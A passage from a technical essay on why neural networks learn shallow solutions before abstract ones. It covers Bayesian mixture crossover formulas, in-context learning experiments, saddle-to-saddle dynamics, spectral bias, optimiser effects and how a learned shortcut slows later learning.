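examples. The numerator is the extra length of the abstract rule, and the denominator is what it saves on each example. With lengths of 2,000 and 50 bits and losses of 0.1 and 0.5 bits, the abstract rule starts 1,950 bits behind and recovers 0.4 bits per example, so it takes the lead after 4,875 examples.

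The change is abrupt, because every 25 examples shift the odds toward the abstract rule by a factor of 2¹⁰, or about a thousand. The odds are roughly a thousand to one for the shallow rule at 4,850 examples and a thousand to one against it at 4,900. Although neither rule has changed, the mixture's output would switch from one to the other in about 1% of the training that came before.

If a shortcut predicts the training data as well as the abstract rule, the denominator is zero and the abstract rule never catches up. Suppose 1% of the pictures of stars and moons broke the usual layout, and each exception added 5 bits to the position rule's prediction loss. The abstract rule's average advantage would be 0.05 bits per example, and with the same lengths the crossover would come at 39,000 examples.

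A memorising solution is easier to overtake because the mixture scores predictions made before the answer arrives, and a table of past answers doesn't help with a sum it does not contain. Guessing among the 199 possible totals of two numbers below 100 adds about 7.6 bits of loss each time, so a 2,000-bit addition rule would make up for its length after roughly 260 such sums.

The formula also allows the opposite order, in which a shorter general rule leads first and a memorising rule with a slightly lower loss overtakes it later. Most of the direct tests involve this order.

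### Tests on networks that learn from examples in their input

In-context learning suits such tests because researchers can write down the rival predictors exactly and compare a network's outputs with each. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained Transformers on a simple prediction problem. Each task was a hidden list of eight numbers, **w**. The network saw up to 16 pairs (**x**, *y*), where *y* was **w**·**x** plus noise, and had to predict each *y* from its **x** and the pairs before it. Training reused a fixed set of *M* tasks but generated new pairs for every sequence.

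The predictor with the lowest possible training loss is a memorising one. It treats the *M* training tasks as the only possibilities and averages them, giving task *i* a weight proportional to e^(−*E*ᵢ/2σ²), where *E*ᵢ is that task's squared error on the pairs so far and σ² is the noise variance. The rival is ridge regression, a standard formula that works for any list **w**. If the rows of **X** hold the inputs so far and **y** holds their answers, its estimate is

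**ŵ** = (**X**ᵀ**X** + σ²**I**)⁻¹ **X**ᵀ**y**

With up to about 64 training tasks, the networks matched the memorising predictor and did badly on new tasks. As the number of tasks grew, they moved towards ridge regression faster than the memorising predictor did, and at 2¹⁵ tasks they solved new ones about as well as ridge regression. The networks also beat a version of the memorising predictor that blurred each stored task by the best possible amount, so blurred memory does not explain their success.

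The most relevant result for the mixture came from adding training sequences without adding tasks. Below a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks, more training moved the network towards memorising. Above the threshold, it moved the network closer to ridge regression, even though the memorising predictor still had the lower training loss. A mixture should not do this, because *n* multiplies any difference in loss, which eventually outweighs a fixed difference in length. Raventós and colleagues concluded that Bayesian inference over the training tasks could not explain the behaviour. They also found that stronger weight decay lowered the threshold, while making a small network deeper or wider raised it.

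*Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (Park, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) studies a problem with four rival predictors. The sequences came from ten-state Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. A predictor could use only how often each state had appeared, or it could use which state tended to follow which. It could then use either kind of statistic to look up the most similar training chains or to estimate the chain directly from the input. Ignoring the order of the states is a shallow solution and looking up known chains is a memorising one, so a network can do either without the other.

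The researchers modelled the output of a two-layer Transformer as a weighted average of the four predictors and fitted the weights. The average came very close to the network's next-state probabilities. With 128 training chains, the error on both familiar and new chains dropped sharply after about 600 steps. As the weights then shifted towards lookup, the error rose again only on new chains.

Park and colleagues fitted the weights afresh at every combination of training time and number of chains, so the fit describes the competition without predicting it. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* replaces the fitted weights with a formula. It models the network's output as a mixture of a memorising predictor M and a generalising predictor G. If the odds on M are e^η to one, then

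η = γ*N*^(1−α) (*L*_G − *L*_M) − ln 2 · (*K*_M^β − *K*_G^β)

where *N* is the amount of training and α, β and γ are constants to fit. With α = 0 and β = 1, setting η to zero gives the crossover formula again, apart from the units of the loss. M has the larger *K* because it has to carry a table of the training tasks, so G leads first.

The three test problems were linear regression, a classification task and predicting balls drawn from urns. Each urn had its own proportions of, say, eight kinds of ball, and the network saw a series of balls from one urn and predicted the next. The generalising predictor adds one to the count of each kind and divides by the total of the new counts, so after 20 balls, five of them red, it gives red a probability of (5 + 1)/(20 + 8), or 21%. The memorising predictor compares the series with the urns used in training. To estimate *K*, the researchers compressed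 each predictor's code, together with any stored table of tasks, using four standard compressors and took the size of the smallest file.

They fitted the three constants on 80% of the combinations of training time and task number and kept the rest for checking. They repeated this for 72 experimental conditions, each covering 11 training runs. The formula explained 97% of the variance in the networks' outputs on regression. Its rank correlation with the outputs was 0.97 on the urns, and its agreement with them was 0.92 on classification. The predicted weight on M also correlated at 0.98 or higher with a separate measure of how close each network was to M or G, which the researchers hadn't used to fit the formula.

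These results support the trade-off between loss and length, but they count against its simplest form. The fit needed both exponents. Without α, the formula had memorising take over much too fast, which means the networks extracted less and less evidence from each additional example. Without β, the formula penalised long rules far too heavily. Lowering β from 1 to 0.5 would move the crossover in the earlier example from 4,875 examples to 94. The starting weight of 2^(−*K*) is therefore a poor guide to when a real network will switch, unless someone has already measured β on similar networks.

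The formula does not cover the earliest stage of training, before the network resembles either predictor, which is when Gwern expects the crudest rules to lead. It also fit poorly in three classification conditions. With few tasks, the compressors gave both predictors about the same length, but the networks clearly memorised, and the researchers had to multiply the size of the generalising predictor's code by five to get a good fit. Networks trained with a constant step size also stopped short of the full switch to memorising that the formula predicts. Gradually reducing the step size brought them closer, though sometimes only temporarily. On regression, it worked with 500 warm-up steps but failed with 5,000.

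The same study disputes the claim that networks above the threshold only move towards the general method. In its regression runs with 256 and 512 tasks, the networks approached both predictors, but the memorising one faster. On this account, the networks would still end up memorising, after a delay that grows faster than linearly with the number of tasks. The delay could become infinite if there were so many tasks that the two predictors gave almost the same outputs. This weakens the objection to a mixture but doesn't remove it. The runs were shorter than those of Raventós and colleagues, and used smaller networks and less noise. Raventós and colleagues saw the distance to ridge regression keep falling in small networks over two million steps. Neither group could train long enough to observe the final state.

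A similar trade-off can occur in a trained network without any change to its weights. In *In-Context Occam's Razor*, Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025) trained Transformers on two kinds of sequence, one in which each symbol depended on the symbol before it and one in which it depended on the last three. The second kind of rule can reproduce any sequence of the first kind, but when given a sequence of the first kind, the networks used only pairs of neighbouring symbols. With three possible symbols, the simpler rule has 6 free probabilities and the other has 54. The more flexible rule spreads probability over many more possible sequences, so Bayesian inference assigns a lower probability under that rule to any particular simple sequence. GPT-4 showed the same tendency when given examples that fitted both "copy the first bit" and "take the majority of three other bits", and followed the copying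 rule. But these results describe how a trained network processes its input, and the training that produced this behaviour may not itself have been Bayesian.

### Gradient descent as a sampler

Gradient descent could behave like a Bayesian learner without explicitly reweighting a list of sub-models, if the noise from its random batches made it visit different settings of the network's parameters in the right proportions. The Langevin equation from physics describes this kind of motion, combining a downhill push with random kicks. Over a long time, a system that follows the equation visits each setting in proportion to e^(−*C*), where *C* is the total loss plus any penalty. If *C* includes a suitable penalty on large parameter values, this distribution is the Bayesian posterior, the probability of each setting given the data.

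*A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) shows that ordinary training would follow that equation only if the batch noise were equally strong in every direction and constant throughout training. That is unlikely in a network that fits its data, because the noise comes from differences between examples' gradients and fades once every example has almost no loss. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) shows that gradient descent with a constant, well-chosen step size moves around an optimum in a way that approximates the posterior. This result applies near a single optimum, whereas switching from a shallow rule to an abstract one probably requires moving between distant regions.

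*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) compared how often training to zero error ended at a particular function with how probable that function was under Bayesian inference, given zero training error. The two probabilities correlated closely across several standard networks and datasets, with smaller differences that depended on the training method. Most of the preference for simple functions therefore came from how networks map weights to functions. As in the counting argument about random programs, many more settings of the weights produce a simple function than a complicated one.

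This evidence concerns the end of training, so we can infer little from it about the order in which rules appear during training. A sampler also differs from a mixture. If the posterior gave counting a 70% probability and nesting 30%, a sampler would produce seven counting networks and three nesting networks in every ten, but a mixture would blend both rules in every network. The 270 networks trained on parentheses look more like samples because they split into clusters with different rules, while the networks that shifted gradually between memorising and generalising predictors look more like mixtures.

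### Weight norm and program length

Weight decay is one candidate for whatever penalises long rules in a real network. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proved that small weights and short programs are closely related in one class of networks. The networks are looped, which means that they apply the same layers repeatedly, and they have a memory that can grow without limit. Their weights can take only multiples of a fixed step δ. For such a network to compute a function *f* with Kolmogorov complexity *K*, the smallest possible weight norm satisfies

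min Σ|*w*ᵢ|^*p* / δ^*p* ≈ *K* / log₂ *K*

and the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as *K* grows. With *p* = 2, the sum is the square of the parameter norm.

The proof relates a network's norm to program length in both directions. A network can be described by listing the positions of its non-zero weights, and each position takes about log₂ of the number of non-zero weights in bits, so a small norm implies a short program. The pattern of zero and non-zero weights can also store a program of *K* bits, with the position of each non-zero weight encoding about log₂ *K* of them. A program of a million bits would need roughly 50,000 weights of the smallest non-zero size.

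So minimising the loss plus a suitably scaled norm penalty compresses the data almost as well as minimising *K* + *nL*. Weight decay could therefore be the source of the preference for short rules, but only at the best possible setting of the weights. The theorem doesn't establish whether gradient descent finds that setting or which rules it passes through on the way. Musat also looked for a matching result about whole mixtures but obtained partial negative results. If the weights are drawn independently from the same distribution, then as the network grows, either networks with small norms almost never occur or almost all networks produce no output.

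The crossover at 4,875 examples between two rules of fixed length also depends on how weight decay is applied. Musat adds the penalty to the total loss over all examples, while ordinary training adds it to the average loss. In ordinary training with a fixed weight decay, the longer rule is favoured at the optimum if it reduces the loss per example by more than the extra penalty on its larger weights. This condition does not depend on the number of examples, so the crossover does not occur. The number of examples still matters for a memorising solution, because its norm has to grow as it stores more of them, which is the basis of the critical dataset size in work on grokking.

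Weight decay also can't be the only source of the preference. In 2017 experiments by Zhang and colleagues, image classifiers still did well on new pictures without weight decay and two other common restraints, though slightly less well than with them.

### Simple in which language?

Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, object to using simplicity as an explanation at all. A theorem in classical learning theory does justify a kind of simplicity. If a learner chooses from a class of rules with limited capacity, meaning limited ability to fit arbitrary labels, then its training error is probably close to its error on new data. Because the theorem is about the class, a small class of only complicated rules gets the same guarantee, while the class of curves sin(α*x*) has unlimited capacity despite having a single adjustable number. Recent explanations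 of neural networks appeal instead to the simplicity of the individual rule that training selects. According to Sterkenburg and colleagues, no comparable theorem links that property to success on new data, and calling it "simplicity" hides a substantive assumption about which rules are good.

They also point out that the length of a rule depends on the language used to write it. A rule's lengths in two general-purpose languages differ by at most a constant, the size of a program that translates between them. The constant is negligible for a large enough *K*, but it may matter for the crossover. If the translator takes 1,000 bits, a change of language could shorten the abstract rule by up to 1,000 bits and lengthen the shallow one by as much. The full 2,000-bit change would exceed the 1,950-bit gap in the earlier example, so the abstract rule would lead from the start.

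For a neural network, the relevant language is whatever its architecture and training make easy to express. The factor of five in the classification experiments shows how this can differ from program code. Copying a label from the input takes little code, but for those Transformers it was apparently much harder than memorising a few items. A crossover formula based on compressed code can therefore predict the wrong order for two solutions.

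Musat derives an error bound that applies to individual networks. Ignoring smaller terms, if a description of 20,000 bits specifies a network that fits a million examples perfectly, the network probably errs on at most about 2% of new ones. Sterkenburg and colleagues respond that such bounds are informative only when some compressible rule happens to fit the data, which is a fact about the data and not a general law. That seems right, and it limits what a mixture can explain. The mixture can explain when an abstract rule will overtake a shallow one, given that the abstract rule exists, predicts better, and is not too long in the network's own terms. Language and arithmetic plausibly meet those conditions, but the mixture does not explain why.

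### Repeated passes over the same data

The crossover depends on the number of different examples, because a Bayesian learner gets no new evidence from seeing an example again. With a fixed set of 3,000 examples, the 2,000-bit abstract rule has a total of 2,000 + 300 = 2,300 bits, and the 50-bit shallow rule has a total of 50 + 1,500 = 1,550 bits. The shallow rule leads by 750 bits, and this lead is the same after a hundred passes through the examples.

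Counting every repetition as fresh evidence would move the crossover into the second pass, but it would also favour memorising. If the answers are yes or no, a table of all 3,000 takes about 3,000 bits and makes no further errors, while the abstract rule still loses 0.1 bits per presentation. The table would therefore overtake the rule after 10,000 presentations, during the fourth pass, and stay ahead. Grokking goes the other way, from memorised answers to a general rule. It also happens after the network has fitted its training examples, when neither solution makes many errors that could shift weight to the other, so some other quantity, such as the parameter norm, has to change during those later passes.

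The tests on in-context learning don't settle this. They used new sequences throughout, so more training steps always meant more distinct examples, and the formula's *N* could stand for either.

### Mixed behaviour and separate parts

A weighted average of two predictors can fit a network's outputs well even if the network doesn't contain two sub-networks. Suppose one predictor gives red a probability of 0.2, the other gives it 0.6, and the network gives it 0.3. Weighting the first predictor by three quarters and the second by one quarter reproduces the network's output, but a single mechanism could also produce 0.3. The evidence is stronger when one pair of weights fits thousands of inputs, as it did for the urns. Even then, a single mechanism that changed gradually during training could produce the same series of outputs.

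The measure of closeness to M or G has a similar limitation, because it assumes that the network lies on a line between the two predictors, and the researchers cut off values outside the range. They describe their account as top-down and leave open how a Transformer would carry out the trade-off or weight the two solutions. Park and colleagues offer only preliminary evidence from inside their networks. A direct test would ablate the parts that seem to carry out one predictor and check whether the outputs then match the other.

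## Why gradient descent learns shallow solutions first

The mixture formula fits networks only once they resemble one of its two predictors. Before then, a network's behavior depends on how quickly gradient descent builds each part of a solution from small random weights. Some parts can form much faster than others, even when the data contain every part from the start. This difference in speed is the best-developed explanation for Gwern's claim that shallow solutions come first.

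### Learning speed in a two-layer network

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, worked out the learning speeds for networks with no nonlinear steps. Such a network can only compute weighted sums of its inputs, so adding a second layer changes how it learns but not what it can represent.

Take one pattern in the input and the output that goes with it. The first layer passes the pattern on with strength *a*, and the second turns it into the output with strength *b*, so the network as a whole has learned the connection with strength *w* = *ab*. Let *s* be the strength of the same connection in the training data. The error for this pattern is ½(*s* − *ab*)², and gradient descent with very small steps changes the two layers at the rates

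d*a*/d*t* = *b*(*s* − *ab*)  and  d*b*/d*t* = *a*(*s* − *ab*)

Each rate contains the other layer's strength, because a change in *a* reaches the output only through *b*. By the product rule, *w* changes at the rate (*a*² + *b*²)(*s* − *w*). If the two layers start out equally strong they stay equal, so *a*² = *b*² = *w* and

d*w*/d*t* = 2*w*(*s* − *w*)

While *w* is small, it grows exponentially at a rate of about 2*s*. It slows down as it approaches *s*. Integrating d*w*/[2*w*(*s* − *w*)] from a starting value *w*₀ to *s*/2 gives the time needed to learn half of the connection:

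*t*½ = ln((*s* − *w*₀)/*w*₀) / (2*s*)

With *w*₀ = 0.001, a connection with *s* = 1 takes ln(999)/2, or about 3.5 units of time, to reach half its target. One with *s* = 0.2 takes ln(199)/0.4, or about 13.2. When the strong connection has reached 90% of its target, at about 4.6, the weak one has reached only 3% of its own. If training stopped then, the network would seem to have learned only the strong connection.

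The second layer causes this ordering. In a single-layer network the rate is *s* − *w*, and both connections reach half strength at time 0.7, approximately. *From Parallel to Sequential* (Jacobs and Burkholz, 2026) gives the general formula for *L* layers, d*w*/d*t* = *Lw*^(2−2/*L*)(*s* − *w*), which reduces to these two cases when *L* is 1 or 2. With more layers, the exponent rises toward 2, so small strengths grow even more slowly at first.

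The derivation assumes that the input patterns are uncorrelated and equally variable, that the layers start out balanced, and that different connections do not compete for the same hidden units. Saxe and colleagues found that the formula was still a reasonable approximation for linear networks with small random starting weights. It also roughly matched networks with a tanh nonlinearity, though they warned that this match probably depends on the problem. Their test data came from a branching tree of categories. In such data the strongest connections separate the broadest branches, so the network learns the most general distinctions first. Whether the strongest connection is a shortcut depends on the data.

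### From one saddle to the next

In the two-layer example, both rates are zero when *a* and *b* are zero, so a network that started exactly there would stay there. This point is a saddle, not a minimum, because the error falls if *a* and *b* move away from zero with the same sign and rises if they move away with opposite signs.

Training slows near a saddle because the gradient is almost zero there. Reducing *w*₀ from a thousandth to a millionth doubles the time the strong connection takes to reach half its target, from 3.5 to 6.9, but the climb from 10% to 90% of the target still takes 2.2. The loss curve therefore shows a long plateau and then a sudden drop. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) extends this to a series of connections. The network stays near each saddle for a time proportional to the logarithm of one over the initial size, then moves to the next in a time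 that does not depend on the initial size.

In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2026) explain why many kinds of network would behave this way, starting with where saddles come from. Suppose a network with one hidden unit has trained until it can improve no further. Adding a second unit with all its weights at zero leaves the output unchanged, and in many architectures it also leaves the gradient at zero. Copying the first unit and splitting its outgoing weight between the two copies has the same effect. Every resting point of a narrow network is therefore also a resting point of a wider one. It is usually a saddle there, because the wider network has more ways to reduce the loss.

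The routes between saddles involve weight settings that keep some units identical or at zero. Two units with identical weights receive identical gradients, so they stay identical. In many architectures, a unit with zero weights also stays at zero. In either case, the network keeps behaving like a narrower one as it trains. The weight settings with this property form an invariant manifold, which is a set that training never leaves after entering it.

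Real networks start near these manifolds but not exactly on them, so something has to make one part of the network grow well ahead of the rest. Zhang and colleagues identify two mechanisms. In linear networks, one part grows faster because some connections in the data are stronger than others. If the initial weights have size ε and the two strongest connections have strengths *s*₁ and *s*₂, then when the weights that learn the first connection reach ordinary size, those that learn the second are still at about ε^(1 − *s*₂/*s*₁). With ε = 0.001 and strengths of 1 and 0.2, that is 0.004. With strengths of 1 and 0.9, it is 0.5, so the network learns both connections at almost the same time, with hardly a plateau between them.

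In a simplified form of attention, the random start matters more, because a unit grows at a rate roughly proportional to the square of its size. The equation d*v*/d*t* = *v*² has the solution *v* = 1/(1/*v*₀ − *t*). If two units start at 0.010 and 0.009, the first is about a tenth larger. At *t* = 99, the first has reached 1 and the second only 0.08, so the first is about twelve times as large.

The network then settles near a saddle where one unit would be enough to compute its output. It stays there while a second unit, or a second direction shared by all units, grows from almost nothing. The loss drops as the network moves to a saddle where two units are needed, and the cycle repeats, with one more unit needed each time, until the network can fit the data.

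In this theory, a solution is simple if the architecture can express it with few units. For a linear network, that means the solution has low rank, so it responds to few independent input patterns. For a network of ReLUs, which are neurons that compute max(0, *x*), it means a function with few kinks. For a convolutional network, it means few kernels, the small filters that the network slides across an image, and for an attention layer, few heads.

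The theory also predicts that adding heads to simplified attention shortens the plateaus, because the largest of many random starting values tend to lie closer together. It predicts that adding neurons to a linear network has little effect. Simulations confirmed both predictions.

How far this carries over to ordinary training is less certain. The saddles and manifolds exist in deep networks, including those with attention layers, but the analysis of movement between them covers only two-layer networks trained with infinitely small steps. It also assumes that training starts close to an invariant manifold, which usually means starting with small weights. With large random initial weights, the plateaus disappear, though at intermediate sizes the network still learns solutions in roughly the same order. Even with small initial weights, tanh networks probably don't move from saddle to saddle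 in general, because the early alignment of their weights doesn't put them on an invariant manifold.

Later work has filled some of these gaps. In *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026) found that the noise from random batches does not fundamentally change the sequence. In *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, Rawal and DeWeese (2026) calculated the length of the first plateau when *r* of the layers start with weights of size ε. As ε shrinks, the length grows as ln(1/ε) for *r* = 2 and as ε^(−(*r*−2)) for larger *r*. With ε = 0.01 and constants left out, it is about 5 for two small layers, 100 for three and 10,000 for four.

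Rawal and DeWeese also found a case without stages. When the network has a single output, it begins learning several features of the target together as it leaves the first saddle, in proportions that the data and the target fix in advance. Their result requires some linear correlation between the inputs and the target, and the theory gives no escape time without one.

The evidence is weaker for large language models. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) describes a proof covering all of training, especially in deeper networks, as an open problem. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) describes the theory as most applicable to early learning and small settings. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, reports that the link between saddles and the specialisation of attention heads is not yet fully established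 in realistic Transformers. It also describes experiments in which gradual changes in many heads combined to produce a sharp transition, so a sudden drop in loss doesn't necessarily mean that one new unit has just switched on.

### What early experiments found

Experiments on ordinary nonlinear networks had shown a similar order several years before this theory. In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) trained a six-layer network to reproduce a curve made of ten sine waves, with frequencies from 5 to 50. The network fitted the low-frequency waves, which vary slowly as the input changes, before the high-frequency ones. It did so even when the highest-frequency wave was ten times as tall as the lowest-frequency one.

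That last result seems to conflict with the two-layer formula, in which a stronger connection is always quicker to learn. The formula leaves out other differences in learning speed because its derivation assumes that all input patterns are equally variable. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning*, proved that in very wide networks each component of the error has its own learning speed, as in the simplified model that Vyas and colleagues used. That speed depends on the architecture and the inputs, not on how large the component is in the target. A taller wave starts with more error, but that error does not shrink proportionally faster. *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019) found that the learning time for a wave of frequency *k* grows as *k*², so a frequency of 50 would take a hundred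 times as long as a frequency of 5.

Frequency also depends on how the inputs are laid out. When Rahaman and colleagues placed the inputs along a flower-shaped curve in the plane, the network's tendency to learn slow waves first weakened as they added petals. The network's inputs are coordinates in the plane, not positions along the curve, and a wave that changes quickly along a winding curve can vary slowly across the plane.

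They also trained a network to distinguish two kinds of handwritten digit after adding high-frequency noise to the target answers. Its error against the clean answers was lowest at around step 200, then rose as the network fitted the noise. Like the image generators trained on parity, the network learned the general pattern before the details specific to its training set. Learning speed is therefore better evidence that shallow solutions come first than that memorising solutions do.

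Later studies found the same bias outside these small tests. Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021), in *Spectral Bias in Practice*, measured it in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Changes to training that raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 tended to produce functions with higher frequencies overall but lower ones near the examples of each class. *On understanding and overcoming spectral biases of deep neural network learning methods* (2025) reports that networks used to solve differential equations learn low frequencies before high ones with other optimisers too, such as L-BFGS.

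Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues asked how much of a network's early success a linear classifier could explain in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019). A linear classifier multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds the products and compares the total with a threshold. They measured how much information the network's predictions carried about the right answers, then subtracted the information those predictions add once the linear classifier's output is known. The remainder is the part of the network's success that the linear classifier explains.

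On four tasks, three with images and one with artificial data, this part was 74% to 80% of the total when the network first did as well as the linear classifier. A random classifier of equal accuracy would have explained between 2% and 52%. The gap was smallest for handwritten digits, at 79% against 52%. These figures show that the two sets of predictions agreed, but the network itself was not necessarily linear. In one small example, its decision boundary was very nonlinear away from the training data.

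As training continued, the explained part levelled off and did not shrink, even after the network had fitted every training example. In these experiments, later gains added to the shallow, linear solution and did not replace it. Convolutional networks with two, four and six layers gave similar results to the simple model, although the stages were less distinct in the larger two.

In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained networks on 32-bit inputs that contained an easy feature and a hard one. A linear rule could read the easy feature from the first 16 bits, while the hard feature, in the other 16, required an XOR, which is true when two values differ. When the hard feature matched the answer 90% of the time and the easy one only 80%, the trained network still relied more on the easy one. If the features make independent errors, the odds are 9 to 4 that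 the hard one is right when they disagree, so the most accurate rule would always follow the hard feature in those cases.

The easy feature was also easier to decode from the network before any training. Hermann and Lampinen found the same with pictures, where colour was easiest to decode from untrained networks, followed by shape and then texture. When two of these features predicted the answer equally well in the training pictures, the trained networks favoured the one that was easier to decode. But Hermann and Lampinen measured which features trained networks favoured, not the order in which networks learned them, and the networks in the 32-bit experiment had only 256 training examples.

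### Optimisers that change the order

The two-layer formula describes plain gradient descent, but most large models train with other update rules. Adam, the usual choice for years, rescales the step for each weight separately. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares the two on points in the plane, where one class forms a single cluster and the other forms two. Networks trained with gradient descent learned a straight boundary based only on horizontal position, while those trained with Adam used both coordinates and learned a bent boundary closer to the best possible one. Adam also did better than stochastic gradient descent on six image and text datasets with misleading surface features.

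Muon, a newer optimiser that DeepSeek used for its V4 model, changes the order more radically. It rescales the update to each weight matrix so that every direction in the matrix changes by the same amount. In the two-layer example with the full dataset at every step, the growth rate becomes √*w*, regardless of the target, until *w* reaches it. The weaker connection therefore reaches its target first, because it has less far to grow.

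Random batches partly restore the earlier order. Jacobs and Burkholz showed that when the noise is large compared with the gradient, the average growth rate becomes √*w*(*s* − *w*), up to a change in the unit of time, and the stronger connection leads again. The times below come from these formulas, with a starting value of 0.001. The units of time differ between rows, so times can be compared only within a row.

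| Training method | Half-time, *s* = 1 | Half-time, *s* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| One layer, gradient descent | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Two layers, gradient descent | 3.5 | 13.2 |
| Two layers, simplified Muon, full dataset | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Two layers, simplified Muon, noisy small batches | 1.7 | 3.6 |

Jacobs and Burkholz also found that smaller batches gave vision and language models representations of lower effective rank, as this account would predict.

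Learning one thing at a time can help or hurt. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) describes a linear network with seven input sources, each with its own code for the numbers 1 to 4, and seven output channels. Training covered only 14 of the 49 pairings of source and channel. With gradient descent on random batches, the network learned one shared representation of the numbers and got the unseen pairings right. With a simplified Muon, it memorised each pairing separately, although both networks fitted the training data perfectly. The abstract solution was the low-rank one in this task, so gradient descent's preference for low rank favoured it.

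In a second experiment, the researchers added to pictures of handwritten digits a single bright pixel whose location gave away the digit. Gradient descent relied on the digit's shape alone for much longer than Muon did. When the pixel was bright enough, the result reversed, and gradient descent did worse than Muon on pictures without the pixel. The pixel was a perfect shortcut at every brightness, but gradient descent favoured it early only when it was also a strong signal.

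### Four meanings of "simple"

"Simple" has at least four meanings in these results. A simple rule may correlate strongly with the answer, as in the two-layer formula, or be easy to extract from the input, as slow waves and colour are. It may also take few units to compute, which is what Zhang and colleagues mean, or be short to describe, which is the sense that matters in a Bayesian mixture. These properties often occur together, but gradient descent learned the digits before the dim pixel, even though the pixel correlated perfectly with the answer and was short to describe.

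Parity separates the properties more clearly. Suppose each input has 40 bits, written as +1 or −1, and the answer is the product of the first 20. Some of the other 20 bits, chosen arbitrarily, match the answer 60% of the time, and the rest match it 40% of the time. One rule multiplies the first 20 bits and is always right. The other flips whichever of the last 20 bits usually disagree with the answer, then takes a majority vote of all 20. It is right about 81% of the time if the bits' errors are independent.

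The product correlates more strongly with the answer than the vote does, and its description is shorter because the voting rule has to list which bits to flip. But the vote needs only one unit, while the product would use up to 80 ReLUs in a construction from Theodosis's lecture notes, *What do deep networks learn and when do they learn it*. The vote is also much easier to extract, because each of its bits is slightly informative by itself. A single bit of the product is useless alone, since changing any other bit reverses the answer. Each of the product's 20 bits therefore has no linear correlation with the answer, so *s* is zero and the half-time in the two-layer formula is infinite.

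Gradient descent would learn the vote first. Theodosis sketches a proof that for the parity of an unknown subset of *d* bits, the useful part of the gradient is typically exponentially small in *d*, so training takes exponentially many steps, although Gaussian elimination can identify the subset from about 2*d* examples. A Bayesian mixture would give more weight to the product from the first example, because the product has the shorter description and the lower loss. The mixture weighs rules that are already available, whereas gradient descent has to find them by following small improvements.

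Gradient descent can learn short parities, as it did with three-bit parity, but the time it takes depends on whether the function can be learned in stages. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, measure this by a function's "leap", the largest number of new inputs that the network must take up at once. The function *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃ has a leap of three. The longer function *x*₁ + *x*₁*x*₂ + *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃ has a leap of one, because each term adds a single input to those already in use. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that learning time grows roughly as *d*, the number of inputs, to the power of the leap or of two, whichever is larger, and they prove a version of this for some functions. With 100 inputs, the estimate is about a million for the short function and ten thousand for the long one, whose extra terms give gradient descent something to learn at each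 stage.

In Gwern's account, superficial rules are both the quickest to learn and the easiest to represent. Learning speed depends on the signal that reaches the weights during training, while ease of representation depends on the size of the finished rule. A network may therefore learn a short abstract rule late, or never, if no part of the rule reduces the loss until the whole is in place.

### One network growing more complex

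None of these theories requires competing sub-networks. By the end of training in the two-layer formula, the network has learned the weak connection and kept the strong one at full strength. In the saddle-to-saddle account, a wide network on its first plateau behaves like a network with one unit. The other units are close to zero or duplicate that unit's work, so they don't support different rules. Zhang and colleagues suggest that, if they have found all the possible saddles, the network would use a solution at every plateau that a narrower sub-network could express. These sub-networks would grow in size over training, with each solution building on the last.

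A single growing network would also learn shallow solutions first, so an early lead for a shallow solution is poor evidence for an ensemble. This kind of growth also explains how a network adds to a solution better than it explains how one solution replaces another. A new component grows in proportion to the remaining error, which is the factor *s* − *w* in the two-layer formula. A shortcut that already fits every training example can therefore leave almost no error to drive the growth of an abstract solution.

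## How a learned shortcut delays or blocks its replacement

The two-layer formula assumes squared error, but classifiers usually train on logistic loss. With that loss, an example has little further influence on training once any feature classifies it confidently.

### How a shortcut uses up the gradient

Suppose a network chooses between two classes. Let its margin *m* on an example be the size of its output, with a positive sign if the output favours the right class and a negative sign if it favours the wrong one. The network gives the right answer a probability of *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*m*)), and the loss is −ln *p*. The derivative of the loss with respect to *m* is −(1 − *p*), so every gradient from this example contains the factor 1 − *p*.

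Before training, the margin *m* is about 0 and the factor is 0.5. Once a shortcut gives the example a margin of 4, *p* is 0.982 and the factor is 0.018, so the network learns any other feature of the same example about 28 times more slowly. The factor never quite reaches zero here, but with hinge loss it is exactly zero for every margin above 1.

In a one-layer network, we can calculate how much a shortcut reduces the learning of a second feature. Suppose both features always indicate the right class, but the shortcut's signal is five times as strong. Each weight grows in proportion to its feature's strength, and a feature's contribution to the margin is its weight times its strength, so the shortcut always contributes 25 times as much. When the margin reaches 4, the weaker feature has contributed only about 0.15, whereas without the shortcut it would have contributed all 4.

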